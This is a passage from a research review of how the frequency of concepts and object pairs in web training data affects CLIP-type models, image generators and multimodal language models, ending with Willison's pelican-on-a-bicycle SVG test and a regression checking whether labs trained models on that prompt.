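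Capping the number of pictures of common concepts doesn't remove the long tail of rare ones either. MetaCLIP, like CLIP, allows at most 20,000 pictures per search phrase. Parashar and colleagues point out that the average phrase has only about 1,200, and that more than half have fewer than 50. Among these are "gyromitra", a fungus, and "poke bonnet", an old-fashioned hat. Some phrases also overlap, so a picture of the same shoe can enter the data under both "sneaker" and "running shoes".

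### Let It Wag!

To measure performance on rare concepts directly, Udandarao and colleagues built a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the rarest in their list, such as the tropical kingbird, the wormsnake and eggnog. They gathered about 130,000 images from Flickr and two search engines, restricting the search to images from after January 2023 to limit overlap with training data. They then removed duplicates and checked the labels by hand.

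All 40 CLIP-type models tested on Let It Wag! did worse than on ImageNet, even though they had only 290 answers to choose from instead of 1,000. The paper describes the drop as up to 20 points, but its full results show that 26 of the 40 models fell by more than 20 points, and one by 37. OpenAI's medium-sized CLIP from 2021, for example, scored 38% on Let It Wag! and 68% on ImageNet.

Better models narrow the gap. Among the high-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. Among models trained on the same data, LAION-2B, ImageNet accuracy rose from 67% for the smallest to 80% for the largest, while accuracy on Let It Wag! rose from 42% to 64%. The best of the 40, a very large model trained on heavily filtered data, reached 72%, against 83% on ImageNet. Those scores date from 2024 or earlier. Liang and colleagues have since reached 52%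 with a medium-sized model that took about 3% of the computing time of OpenAI's.

### Scarce or merely difficult?

Many of the rare concepts in Let It Wag! are bird species, dog breeds or aircraft models, which are hard to tell apart however many pictures a model has seen. *LIFT+* (2025) tests CLIP on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs covering 8,142 species. CLIP identifies an organism's kingdom or phylum very accurately but its species poorly. Any one species is rarer in the data than its phylum, but it also has far closer lookalikes, and a correlation between frequency and accuracy can't separate the effects of rarity and similarity.

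Parashar and colleagues tested the effect of a name's frequency while keeping the images, and the difficulty of telling them apart, the same. ImageNet calls one of its classes "cash machine", but "ATM" is about ten times more frequent in LAION's captions. Accuracy on that class rose when the researchers used "ATM" in the candidate caption instead, and using more frequent names for other classes improved overall results. The improvement shows that the frequency of a name matters, but not how much the number of images matters.

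Retraining is a stronger test. Liang and colleagues changed how often a model saw each of 50,000 groups of similar pictures. They drew from each group in proportion to its size raised to the power of 0.2, so a group of a million pictures supplied only about four times as many training examples as a group of a thousand, instead of a thousand times as many. The model therefore saw pictures from small groups repeatedly. The table compares a model trained this way on a filtered subset of DataComp with one given the same amount of training on a random half of that subset.

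| Test | Random half | Small groups boosted |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 64.5% | 69.2% |
| Let It Wag! | 35.5% | 46.5% |
| 200 bird species | 50.7% | 65.2% |
| Aircraft models | 10.1% | 14.2% |
| Car models | 83.7% | 74.7% |

The birds were no easier to tell apart the second time, so the 14.5-point gain came from the change in training. The score for cars fell. The web is probably full of pictures of cars for sale, and boosting small groups would have reduced the share of car pictures in the training data. Aircraft remained very hard, which suggests that scarcity isn't their only problem.

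In a smaller experiment, the researchers varied the power. Accuracy on Let It Wag! was 5.1% when they exaggerated the web's imbalance with a power of 2, 13.4% when they left the proportions alone, 20.2% at a power of 0.2, and 19.5% when every group counted equally. This is good evidence that scarcity causes part of the failure on rare concepts. It doesn't give the slope of the trend for any one concept, because each group is a set of lookalikes that may include several species.

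In *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2025) tagged 128 million pictures with the concepts they contain, then chose each training batch so that concepts appeared about equally often. This raised scores on Let It Wag! by 1.0 to 2.4 points. The scores were still very low, rising from 5.1% to 7.5% in the best case, because the models trained on far fewer examples than a full-scale CLIP.

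### Noise and averages

Errors in the counts probably make the trend look weaker than it is. Let It Wag! includes the Scottish terrier and the ladle among its rare concepts, but both are probably common on the web. If a program counts a fairly common concept as rare, the model will do well on it, which raises the average accuracy for "rare" concepts and flattens the trend. The table of accuracies by frequency may therefore understate how badly CLIP does on concepts that are truly rare.

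The lines in the plots also join averages over many concepts, so a group that averages 50% could mix concepts the model nearly always recognises with ones it nearly always misses. Udandarao and colleagues show the uncertainty around each average, which is much larger for very frequent concepts than for moderately frequent ones. The trend is a good guide to how well a model will do on a large set of concepts, but not to whether it will recognise a particular one, such as a shoebill.

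### Image generators

The evidence on image generators is weaker, mainly because generated images are harder to score than answers. For the 24 generators, Udandarao and colleagues' main plots use an aesthetic score, a program's estimate of how attractive a picture is. The score rose with concept frequency, but an attractive picture of a heron would score well even if the prompt had asked for a pelican.

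CLIP scores for how well each picture matched its prompt followed a similar trend. But CLIP is itself worse at rare concepts, so a low score may be CLIP's error. Human ratings from an existing benchmark showed inconsistent trends.

The researchers therefore ran a small study of their own on faces. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from 2022, for headshots of 360 public figures whose names appear in the captions of LAION-Aesthetics with widely varying frequency. Six volunteers compared the results with a real photograph and rated their accuracy as "yes", "somewhat" or "no", so an attractive portrait of the wrong person would fail. The average score rose log-linearly with the frequency of the name. Differences in difficulty are less likely to explain this result for faces, since an obscure politician's face is presumably no harder to draw than a film star's.

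Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, studied faces and art styles on a larger scale. They wanted to know how many training images a generator needs before it can produce a recognisable likeness. The direct method would be to train a new generator for each number of images, which they estimate would cost about $10 million for a single person or style. Instead, they compared different people and styles within one trained model:

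1. They chose 1,600 people and art styles, covering a wide range of frequencies.
2. For each, they found the training images whose captions contained the name, and used a recognition model to discard those that didn't show the person or style. On average only 60% did.
3. They generated 1,000 images of each and had a program measure how closely these resembled the real ones.
4. They sorted the people and styles by frequency and looked for the point at which the resemblance jumped.

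For three versions of Stable Diffusion, the jump came at 200 to 600 images, depending on the version and on whether the subject was a face or a style. The method assumes that one painter's style is about as easy to learn as another's, that nothing else varies along with frequency, and that every image helps equally. Verma and colleagues tested the first assumption, and it held. Their threshold doesn't contradict a log-linear trend, because a program that looks for a break will place one on many rising curves, and a likeness can improve steadily before people start to recognise it.

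Udandarao and colleagues also gave three generators prompts for the 25 rarest concepts in Let It Wag! and 25 of the most common. For each generated picture, a program found the most similar real photograph in a collection and checked whether that photograph showed the requested concept. The success rate was 8 to 13 points lower for the rare concepts. One generator drew the wrong bird for a chuck-will's-widow, an American nightjar, and a picture meant to show an ocarina was not recognisable as one. All three generators are now several years old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

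### What carries over to language models

Language models show the same dependence on frequency when they learn facts from text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

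Researchers working with text could test the causes more thoroughly than those working with pictures have. People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, so those questions weren't harder in themselves. The researchers then trained a smaller language model twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many documents, but hardly changed on those that had few, because the first model had usually got them wrong too.

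There is no equivalent study of how multimodal language models learn to recognise things, because their developers seldom release the training images. The closest is Qu and Xie's result for language models that read images through CLIP, but it concerns pairs of words. Other researchers have to use a proxy for how often a concept appears in the training data.

*Think Before You Link* (2026) tested vision-language models on entity linking, in which the model reads a passage with a picture and decides which Wikipedia entry a name refers to. The paper measured a subject's rarity by the number of languages in which Wikipedia has an article on it.

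On the rarest 5% of subjects by that measure, Pangea, a multilingual multimodal model, was right 47.6% of the time, against 63.9% for a system that could reason and look things up in Wikipedia. The system's lead was 6.9 points across all subjects and 23.3 points on the hardest sets of rare ones. Reasoning without the lookup didn't help significantly with rare subjects, which suggests that the models lacked the information and couldn't work it out. However, the measure of rarity is crude and missed many of the rare subjects on which the model failed.

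A multimodal language model may also be able to describe a thing without being able to recognise it. *FIKA-Bench* (2026) reviews several tests in which such models do badly at distinguishing closely related categories. One of them, Finer, traces the failures to a gap between what a model has learned from text and what it can connect with a picture. Such a model could correctly describe a shoebill's clog-shaped bill and still misname the bird in a photograph. In that case, the number of captioned pictures of the bird would predict recognition better than the number of times it is mentioned anywhere.

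Developers also decide how much of the web's rarer material their models are trained on. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a multimodal language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a large training set built around named things such as animals, plants and landmarks. Alibaba deliberately included more examples of well-known things than of obscure ones. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* describes the opposite approach. Shoebills could therefore make up quite different shares of the training data for two models that draw on the same web pictures.

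## Web-data studies of object pairs

A model that recognises pelicans and bicycles separately may still fail on a pelican riding a bicycle, so the single-concept trend doesn't show how well models handle combinations. Two studies from 2025 compared CLIP's performance on combinations with its training data, and their findings seem to conflict. Wiedemer and colleagues found that CLIP handles new combinations about as well as known ones if it has seen each object often enough. Qu and Xie found that CLIP is much worse at recognising a common object when the object appears in an unusual pairing.

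### New combinations in everyday photographs

Wiedemer and colleagues tested eleven CLIP models on two standard collections of captioned photographs, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K. Given a caption, the model ranks the photographs by how well they match it, and succeeds if the right one is among the first ten. It also ranks the captions for a given photograph. The researchers counted a combination of objects as new if the objects never all appeared in the same training example.

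When the models searched for photographs, they did about as well on new combinations as on known ones, judging by eye from the paper's plots. For the models trained on LAION-400M, success rates in both groups lie between roughly 70% and 90%. The results were similar although the new combinations were at a slight disadvantage, because they tended to contain rarer objects. Their average frequencies run up to about 200,000 training examples, against 600,000 for the known combinations.

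When the models searched for captions, they did slightly worse on new combinations. This comparison is less reliable because few photographs showed a known combination (98 of about 4,500 for CC-3M and 509 of about 4,600 for LAION-400M).

The geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies predicted success in both directions, for both known and new combinations, and the fits were statistically significant for every model. The same held for a model trained on the synthetic images of SynthCI-30M. Since one rare object sharply lowers the geometric mean, the researchers conclude that the rarest object in a combination is what limits success. They also conclude that CLIP has learned to represent objects independently of one another, even though some objects appear together in the training data far more often than others.

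Unlike the trend for single concepts, this one looked roughly straight when plotted against raw frequency instead of its logarithm. The method may have hidden a logarithmic bend, because the researchers dropped examples with extreme frequencies and fitted a logistic curve, which is nearly straight in its middle part.

Many of the new combinations are also less new than they sound. The paper's definition requires the model to have seen each object only without the others, but its filter ignores partial matches. The filter also misses objects that captions don't mention, so CLIP's image encoder may have seen many dogs on couches in photographs captioned "my dog".

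### Unusual pairs in generated pictures

Qu and Xie wanted pairs that people rarely photograph, so they generated pictures of them. They built their test, GenPairs, in four steps:

1. They searched the words of LAION-400M's captions for pairs in which exactly one word names an ImageNet category, such as "muffin" and "rifle". They included pairs that never share a caption.
2. They selected 200,000 pairs that cover the whole range of pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure of how much more often two words occur together than by chance.
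3. For each pair, a language model wrote a one-sentence caption that made both words the focus of the picture.
4. The image generator Flux.1-dev drew the caption.

CLIP then had to name the ImageNet class. Its accuracy rose with the PMI of the pair (r = 0.97) and was 14 points higher for the top 5% of PMI values than for the bottom 5%. That was a relative difference of 30%, which would put the two accuracies at about 47% and 33%. When the researchers averaged the PMI of all the word pairs in each caption, the correlation was 0.99 and the gap was 18 points.

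Larger models helped little. Among four CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, the gap was 14.8 points for the smallest and 13.4 for the largest.

The paper's examples illustrate the low end of the range. One caption describes a marksman whose rifle has a blueberry muffin on its stock, and CLIP labelled the picture "Dutch oven". Another describes a music speaker with melted butter dripping onto it, which CLIP labelled "joystick". The first mistake suggests that CLIP responded to the muffin instead of the rifle. A person might also hesitate over a single label for that picture, but would not choose "Dutch oven".

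The correlation of 0.97 overstates how well PMI predicts CLIP's answers on single pictures. The paper doesn't explain how it calculated r, but CLIP gets each picture either right or wrong, so a value this high must come from averages over groups of pictures with similar PMI. The correlation for single pictures can be roughly estimated by assuming that accuracy rises steadily with PMI and that PMI values follow a bell curve. The top and bottom 5% of pictures are then about 4.1 standard deviations apart on average, so a 14-point gap in accuracy means a rise of 3.4 points per standard deviation of PMI. Single answers vary much more, with a standard deviation of about 49 points when 40% of them are right. The correlation across single pictures would therefore be 3.4 ÷ 49, or about 0.07. PMI reliably predicts CLIP's average accuracy on thousands of pictures, but it is almost useless for predicting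 whether CLIP will recognise the object in a single picture.

### Pasting objects into photographs

Flux.1-dev also learned from training data and may draw unusual pairs badly, so some errors attributed to CLIP could be the generator's. Qu and Xie acknowledge this risk and reduce it in their second test, ImageNet-Paste, by starting from real ImageNet photographs. They generated each extra object alone on a white background, cut it out, shrank it to at most 10% of the photograph's size and pasted it at a random place. For each class they chose objects with a range of PMI values, so the mix of classes should be similar at high and low PMI.

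Accuracy again rose with PMI (r = 0.75), and was 10 points higher for photographs that received a typical companion object than for those that received an unusual one. This gap doesn't measure how much accuracy CLIP lost compared with the untouched photographs.

The researchers then trained CLIP further on ImageNet photographs with pasted objects. On new photographs edited in the same way, the gap shrank from 10 points to 1. On GenPairs, however, this training weakened the link between PMI and accuracy no more than training on unedited photographs did. The model had probably learned to ignore small pasted objects, which is easier than learning to recognise a rifle whatever objects appear with it. Qu and Xie suggest that their two tests measure different aspects of the model, both of which depend on how often concepts occur together.

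### How both results can hold

The two studies differ in nearly every part of their design:

| | Test of new combinations | Tests of unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **What counts as unfamiliar** | the objects never all appear in one training example | two words share fewer captions than chance predicts |
| **Pictures** | photographs of everyday scenes | generated pictures, or photographs with a pasted object |
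| **Task** | find the match within ten tries | name the class in one try |
| **Other objects** | further clues | possible distractions |
| **Predictor** | geometric mean of the separate frequencies | PMI |

Wiedemer and colleagues would class a photograph of a dog, a frisbee, a bench and an umbrella as new even if web data contained many examples of each pair and its PMI values were therefore unremarkable. People took and captioned these photographs in ordinary life, so the collections contain few odd pairs, such as a muffin on a rifle. CLIP can do well on the new combinations and still have trouble with odd pairs. Wiedemer and colleagues leave open how to account for partial overlaps.

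The tasks also differ in how much the other objects in a picture help. When the model looks for the photograph that matches a caption, it can use every object as a clue. If it recognises the dog and the frisbee, it may find the right photograph among a few thousand even if it misses the bench. In classification, the correct label has to score higher than 999 others, and a muffin in the picture does not help the model identify a rifle. But an object that typically appears with the labelled one may help, as in one of the high-PMI pictures, which shows a banana at a breakfast table.

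The two predictors can even point in opposite directions. With the invented counts used earlier for a set of 400 million captions, suppose that the pelican never shares a caption with either a bicycle or a unicycle:

| Pair | Captions expected by chance | PMI (adding one to the count) | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| pelican, bicycle | 200 | −5.3 | 283,000 |
| pelican, unicycle | 2 | −0.7 | 28,000 |

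By PMI, the pelican on a bicycle is the more unusual pair, because two common things would be expected to appear together more often than two rarer ones. By the geometric mean it should be the easier pair, because CLIP's training data contains far more bicycles than unicycles. Among pairs that never occur together, PMI always falls as the objects become more common, so if PMI were all that mattered, CLIP should do worse on new pairs made of common objects. Wiedemer and colleagues found that it did better as the objects became more common, though many of their examples have more than two objects and so don't test this exactly. A good predictor probably needs both the frequencies of the individual objects and a measure of how they occur together.

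### Distracting companions

*Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) separates recognition errors caused by a distracting companion object from those caused by the image generator drawing an object badly. The study measured how typical a pair of objects is with PMI, rescaled to run from −1 to 1 and calculated from COCO, a set of about 117,000 photographs in which people have labelled 80 kinds of object. It then compared how well models recognise an object among typical and atypical companions.

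In real photographs, OpenAI's CLIP scored 9.5 points lower when an object had atypical companions, and OpenCLIP, a version trained on two billion captioned images, scored 11.0 points lower. These gaps, measured without an image generator, are similar to those in the pasting test. The other kinds of model in the study also did worse with atypical companions, and the smallest gap among those tested on real photographs was 5.4 points.

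Real photographs contain few very odd pairs, so the researchers also generated 5,523 scenes, pairing each object with up to five others. Automatic checks removed scenes with missing or unintended objects. The table gives F1 scores for DINOv3, an image model trained without captions, after further training on COCO. F1 penalises both missing an object and reporting one that isn't there.

| Companions | Typical | Atypical |
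|---|---|---|
| none (only the background varies) | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| 1 | 91.0 | 79.2 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 64.2 |
| 3 | 88.3 | 54.0 |
| 4 | 88.6 | 48.0 |

The gap comes almost entirely from atypical companions, each of which lowered the score, while typical ones hardly changed it. CLIP's gap also grew with each added companion. Detectors, which mark each object with a box, were less affected. The score of one detector, Co-DINO, fell from 87.9 with no companions to 77.3 with four atypical ones.

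To check whether faulty pictures explained the failures, Gairola and colleagues asked people to name every object they could identify in 200 scenes. People named the main object in 98.3% of scenes that showed it alone and in 97.3% of scenes that paired it with objects it never appears with in COCO. DINOv3 fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. The final test used a stricter automatic check than the early version people saw, so faulty pictures are unlikely to explain much of the final gap. The result doesn't rule out faulty pictures in GenPairs, which came from a different generator and had no such filter, but it shows that a large gap can exist in pictures that people read easily.

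OpenCLIP's gap on the generated scenes shrank from 16.5 points for the smallest model to 11.0 for the largest, but more training data didn't narrow it. At the same model size, the gap was 10.8 points for OpenAI's CLIP and 14.7 for OpenCLIP, which had five times as many training pairs. The two training sets also differed in how they were filtered, so the amount of data may not explain OpenCLIP's larger gap.

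The study's weakness is that it uses typicality in COCO as a proxy for typicality in the models' training data. A toaster and a giraffe never appear together in COCO's photographs but may well do so among two billion web images. When the researchers sorted COCO's photographs by pair statistics from a different collection, Objects365, the gaps for three models shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points but did not disappear. They did not repeat this check for CLIP.

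A similar pattern appears when multimodal language models identify objects in edited photographs. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) reports that the surrounding scene helps the models when the object fits and distracts them when it doesn't.

### Part counts and pair counts on one dataset

Guo and Wray (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, tested both ideas together, but on actions in video instead of objects in photographs. Their model, EgoVLPv2, matches descriptions with short videos filmed from the camera wearer's viewpoint. It learned from EgoClip, a collection of narrated videos, and they tested it on kitchen videos from a different collection, EPIC-KITCHENS-100. Each description pairs a verb with a noun, such as "cut onion". They counted how often the verb, the noun and the pair appear in EgoClip.

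The test had 8,648 queries with a verb-noun pair that the model had seen in training, and 713 where it had seen both words but not the pair. In video search, its mean average precision, which is higher when relevant videos rank nearer the top, was 24.3 on seen pairs and 14.9 on unseen ones. It scored 15.0 on another 307 queries with an unseen verb or noun, so having seen both words brought no advantage if the pair was new.

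This looks like the opposite of the finding on photographs, but here "unseen" refers to the pair itself, not to a longer list of objects. Unseen pairs may also contain rarer verbs and nouns, which would lower the score for a different reason.

To separate the two effects, Guo and Wray fitted an equation to the seen pairs that predicts the score from the logarithms of the verb, noun and pair counts. If the verb and noun counts stay fixed, raising the pair count is the same as raising PMI, so this analysis directly tests the claim about unusual pairs. The table shows how much of the variation in score between pairs the counts explain. The second score, nDCG, also measures ranking and gives partial credit for partly matching results.

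| Search | Score | Verb and noun counts | Verb, noun and pair counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| videos for a description | average precision | 1.8% | 9.4% |
| videos for a description | nDCG | 7.3% | 20.3% |
| descriptions for a video | average precision | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| descriptions for a video | nDCG | 12.9% | 15.9% |

Pair counts improved the prediction in all four cases, so the frequency of the parts alone isn't enough. In video search, a tenfold higher pair count went with about seven more points of average precision. Even the best equation leaves about 80% of the variation unexplained. These figures look much weaker than a correlation over grouped averages because they come from individual verb–noun pairs.

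Better scores on familiar pairs didn't mean that the model had learned how verbs and nouns combine. The researchers showed the model a video with its correct description and two altered ones, one with the wrong noun and one with the wrong verb. For pairs more common in training, the model favoured the correct noun more strongly but the correct verb slightly less strongly. In another test, they added a small network that adjusted each description's score according to its counts. This raised average precision from 32.9 to 33.7 overall, but lowered it from 26.1 to 24.5 on unseen pairs, and the model became no better at rejecting altered descriptions. The overall gain disappeared when the network received the counts of other, randomly chosen descriptions instead.

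The retrieval tests on photographs measure whether a model can identify which objects are present, and a model may pass them without distinguishing which object is doing what. Wiedemer and colleagues studied only objects, and they expect that success on more complex combinations, such as several objects with different properties, may be harder to predict. A pelican on a bicycle is one of these harder cases, because a picture of a pelican standing beside a bicycle contains the same two objects.

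### Drawing unusual pairs

Evidence on image generators is older and consists partly of single examples. *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023) compared how well a generator drew subject-relation-object combinations with how often they appeared in its training data. Failures differed with frequency. In five of the paper's six examples for combinations that appeared at most three times, the generator drew only the subject or only the object. In the six failures for frequent combinations, it always drew the subject and often the object, but tended to replace the requested relation with a more common one. Some prompts with relations that appeared at most ten times succeeded, so low frequency doesn't guarantee failure.

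*GenEval* (2023), a test of whether image generators draw the requested objects, also reports a success on a seemingly rare pair. Stable Diffusion drew a dog with a potted plant, although a CLIP search of LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images, found no such picture. The search may have missed examples, since photographs of dogs beside houseplants almost certainly exist on the web.

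The captions may be part of the problem. *DOS* (2025) found that more than 63% of the captions in LAION-400M have fewer than three noun phrases, so generators are trained on relatively few descriptions of several objects. It also found that two objects appear together in captions much less often when their usual backgrounds differ. Pelicans and bicycles are such a pair, since pelicans usually appear on water and bicycles in streets.

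### Language models that read images through CLIP

Qu and Xie extended their analysis to LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal language model that uses CLIP to process images. They trained one version using a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M and compared it with the public version, which uses OpenAI's CLIP. The table shows how accuracy varied with the average PMI of the words in each question and its answer. VQAv2 contains general questions about photographs, and TextVQA contains questions about text that appears in them.

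| Test | LAION CLIP: correlation | LAION CLIP: gap | OpenAI CLIP: correlation | OpenAI CLIP: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 0.70 | 15 points | 0.76 | 10 points |
| VQAv2, open questions | 0.62 | 15 points | 0.73 | 13 points |
| VQAv2, yes/no questions | 0.80 | 4 points | not reported | not reported |

Larger CLIP models again narrowed the gaps only slightly, for example from 15.8 to 14.0 points on the open questions of VQAv2.

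The researchers conclude that CLIP passes its weakness on to the language model. That is plausible, but the test can't rule out another cause. Because the PMI includes the answer, it also measures how easy the answer is to guess from the question. For example, "banana" is a good guess for the fruit on a breakfast table, even without seeing the image. Both versions of LLaVA share a language model that has learned such associations from its own training text, which could also explain why their results are so similar.

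On yes/no questions whose correct answer was "yes", LLaVA also answered "yes" more often as the PMI of the words in the question, a measure of how strongly they co-occur, rose (r = 0.77). Qu and Xie interpret this as a tendency to say "yes" whatever the image shows. Their result doesn't establish that, because a model that recognises familiar pairs better would also answer "yes" more often when "yes" is correct. Distinguishing the two explanations requires questions about things that are absent from the image.

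Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) asked such questions in *When Prompts Override Vision*. For each photograph, they picked an absent object whose PMI with the objects in the scene was as high as possible, such as a baseball cap at a baseball game where nobody wears one. They also asked about an object that was present and an unrelated absent one, such as a statue. The table compares accuracy on the plausible absent object with the average for the other two.

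| Model | Present and unrelated objects | Plausible but absent object |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 93.0% | 54.6% |
| Molmo | 91.5% | 61.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 96.4% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.2% | 86.8% |

All four models wrongly answered "yes" more often when the object suited the scene, which supports the interpretation that they lean towards "yes". The effect varies greatly between models. Some of these errors may come from the labels, since an object that the researchers' detectors missed most likely belongs in the scene. Questions that presupposed an absent object, such as which logo is on the cap, caused even more errors. Qwen2-VL pointed out the false assumption in 59% of cases and Molmo in 29%. *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same explanation with altered images and also found that models associate objects that often occur together, to varying extents.

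The lean may come mainly from the language side. *NoLan* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder alone on questions where the full model had reported absent objects, and CLIP could usually tell whether the object was there. The absent objects in that test were random, so the result may not hold for an absent object that suits the scene. If it does, counts of captioned images would cover only part of the relevant training data, because the text that taught the language model to expect caps at baseball games would matter too.

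Newer models still had difficulty with objects that don't fit their surroundings. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) used 50 questions about whether an object was in a photograph. The objects that were present suited the scene, and the absent ones did not. The study then changed the object in each question but kept the photograph, so that the scene suggested the wrong answer. GPT-5's F1 score fell from 100 to about 61, and the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's fell from 98 to 58. Guessing would score about 50. In a larger test with 2,000 questions, the two models scored 78.6 and 79.6.

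Part of the drop may be due to the objects' size instead of how unexpected they were. Li and colleagues argue that the difficulty of seeing the objects can't explain the drop because the photographs were the same, but the questions were about different objects. In one photograph of a baseball field, the original question was about the bat and the new one was about a vehicle, which might be small or far away. For objects that were present, the larger test also used only those that took up less of the picture than the median object. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its scores may no longer describe the best models.

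## Tests of frontier language models drawing in code

Most of the limits described so far were found in models that work directly with images, and they may not apply to language models that draw in code. Because people lack access to the training data of the strongest language models, they have tested these models by asking for unlikely pictures and judging the results.

### From a unicorn to a pelican

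In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a drawing language for scientific figures. They presented the result as evidence that the model understood visual and geometric concepts despite having trained only on text. In *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) object that this was a single prompt and that it tested the model in text, the medium it had trained on. Unicorns are also common in stories and clip art, so the drawing was little evidence about rare concepts.

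Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested text-only models more systematically in *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*. They asked GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models to draw 1,500 arrangements of simple shapes, 1,000 objects and 1,000 scenes, using four drawing languages. To score a picture, they used CLIP to compare it with all the captions in the same set and recorded the rank of the correct one. These rankings agreed well with people's judgements (r = 0.82).

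The models drew shapes best and scenes worst. They managed some unusual combinations, such as a birthday cake in the shape of a car, but their drawings lacked texture and precise outlines. They also had trouble showing objects in contact, which matters for a pelican on a bicycle because its feet have to meet the pedals. The test didn't measure the effect of rarity, since its objects were the 1,000 most frequent in a collection of labelled photographs and its scenes came from captions of everyday scenes.

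Sharma and colleagues also told the models that their code didn't represent the concept accurately and asked them to do better. After 20 rounds, GPT-3.5's average score approached GPT-4's. Repeated feedback also worked better than making 20 separate attempts and keeping the best. GPT-3.5 received no picture and no new information about the concept, so its first drawing can't have used everything it had learned. Park and colleagues found that diffusion models, too, could sometimes draw things they didn't draw when asked in the ordinary way.

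The models were much worse at recognising drawings from their code than at making them. Sharma and colleagues had people draw objects and scenes in a simple program that recorded each step as code, then asked the models which of five descriptions fitted the code. GPT-4 chose correctly for 23% of the objects and 21% of the scenes, where guessing would score 20%. GPT-3.5 reached 38% on scenes. The models tended to fail on drawings that showed things in unusual ways.

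In October 2024, Willison began his own test with the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". He ran it on 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew two circles joined by a triangle and, on top, a grey oval with a beak that looked like a banana.

Later research suggests how a model can draw something in code that it has mostly read about. Willison summarises a 2025 study in which Anthropic's researchers looked for features, patterns of activity inside a model that respond to a particular concept. The feature for eyes responded to eyes in prose, in faces made of typed characters and in SVG code. It responded to a circle in SVG only when the circle was inside a face. In the code for a pelican on a bicycle, features for wheels, feet and tail responded to the corresponding parts. When the researchers suppressed the feature for smiling,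 the model changed a smiling SVG face into a frowning one. If a model uses the same features for text and for drawings, even a count of pelican SVG files would leave out much of the relevant training data.

### Castillo's grid of animals and vehicles

By 2026 the pelican test was so well known that many people suspected developers of training their models to pass it. *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) tested this suspicion with 48 prompts, worded almost exactly like Willison's, that paired eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). Seven models drew each prompt three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings. Three models came from Chinese developers (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max) and four from American ones (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra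 and Grok 4.5).

Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action in each picture from 1 to 5. Castillo averaged the three ratings to get one score per picture. If a developer had trained a model on the famous prompt, that model's pelicans, bicycles or pelicans on bicycles should have scored higher than expected for their difficulty.

The raw rankings showed no evidence of this. The pelican on a bicycle came 42nd of the 48 combinations. The pelican came sixth of the eight animals, behind the cat, whale, raccoon, heron and antelope, and all seven models drew cats, whales and raccoons better than pelicans. The bicycle came fifth of the six vehicles, and Luna found a missing or disconnected part in two thirds of the bicycle pictures. Planes came last among the vehicles, partly because models often took "plane" to mean a flat surface and drew the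 animal standing on it.

Castillo points out that a low rank for the pelican on a bicycle doesn't rule out that a model was trained on the test, because the pelican may be hard to draw. Even after such training, a model might draw it worse than a cat on a skateboard.

### What the regression could detect

To allow for difficulty, Castillo fitted an equation to all 1,008 scores. It splits each score into parts:

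score = the model's general level + the difficulty of the combination + the model's extra skill with pelicans + its extra skill with bicycles + its extra skill with pelicans on bicycles + chance

The last "extra skill" applies only to pelicans on bicycles, while the other two apply to every picture with a pelican or a bicycle. For example, with invented numbers, if the average model scores 3.4 on pelicans on bicycles, and model A scores 0.2 above average on combinations with neither a pelican nor a bicycle, then model A should score about 3.6 on pelicans on bicycles. If it scores 4.1, that is 0.5 more than expected. If its pelicans on boats and cats on bicycles are no better than expected, the equation attributes the whole 0.5 to the pair, which would look like training on the test.

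The table gives the range of the real estimates across the seven models. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least that far from zero if the model had no extra skill.

| Extra skill | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelicans, on any vehicle | −0.11 | +0.14 | 0.25 |
| Bicycles, with any animal | −0.18 (Grok 4.5) | +0.27 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 0.022 |
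| Pelicans on bicycles | not stated | +0.35 (GLM-5.2) | above 0.05 |

Only Gemini's result for bicycles is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Castillo ran 21 tests, three for each model, and chance alone would produce about one such result. A standard correction for the number of tests lowers the threshold to about 0.002, and Gemini's p-value is well above that.

However, the uncertainty is large, at about 0.6 points either way on average by Castillo's estimate. This average presumably describes the estimates for the famous pair, which rest on just three drawings per model, because his p-values imply a range of only about 0.2 points either way for the bicycle estimates. With that much uncertainty, a true boost of 0.6 points would come out as significant only about half the time, and a smaller one less often. The boost would have to be nearly 0.9 points, on a scale of 1 to 5, to have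 an 80% chance of a significant result. The experiment is therefore evidence against heavy training on the pair, but it doesn't rule out a modest amount.

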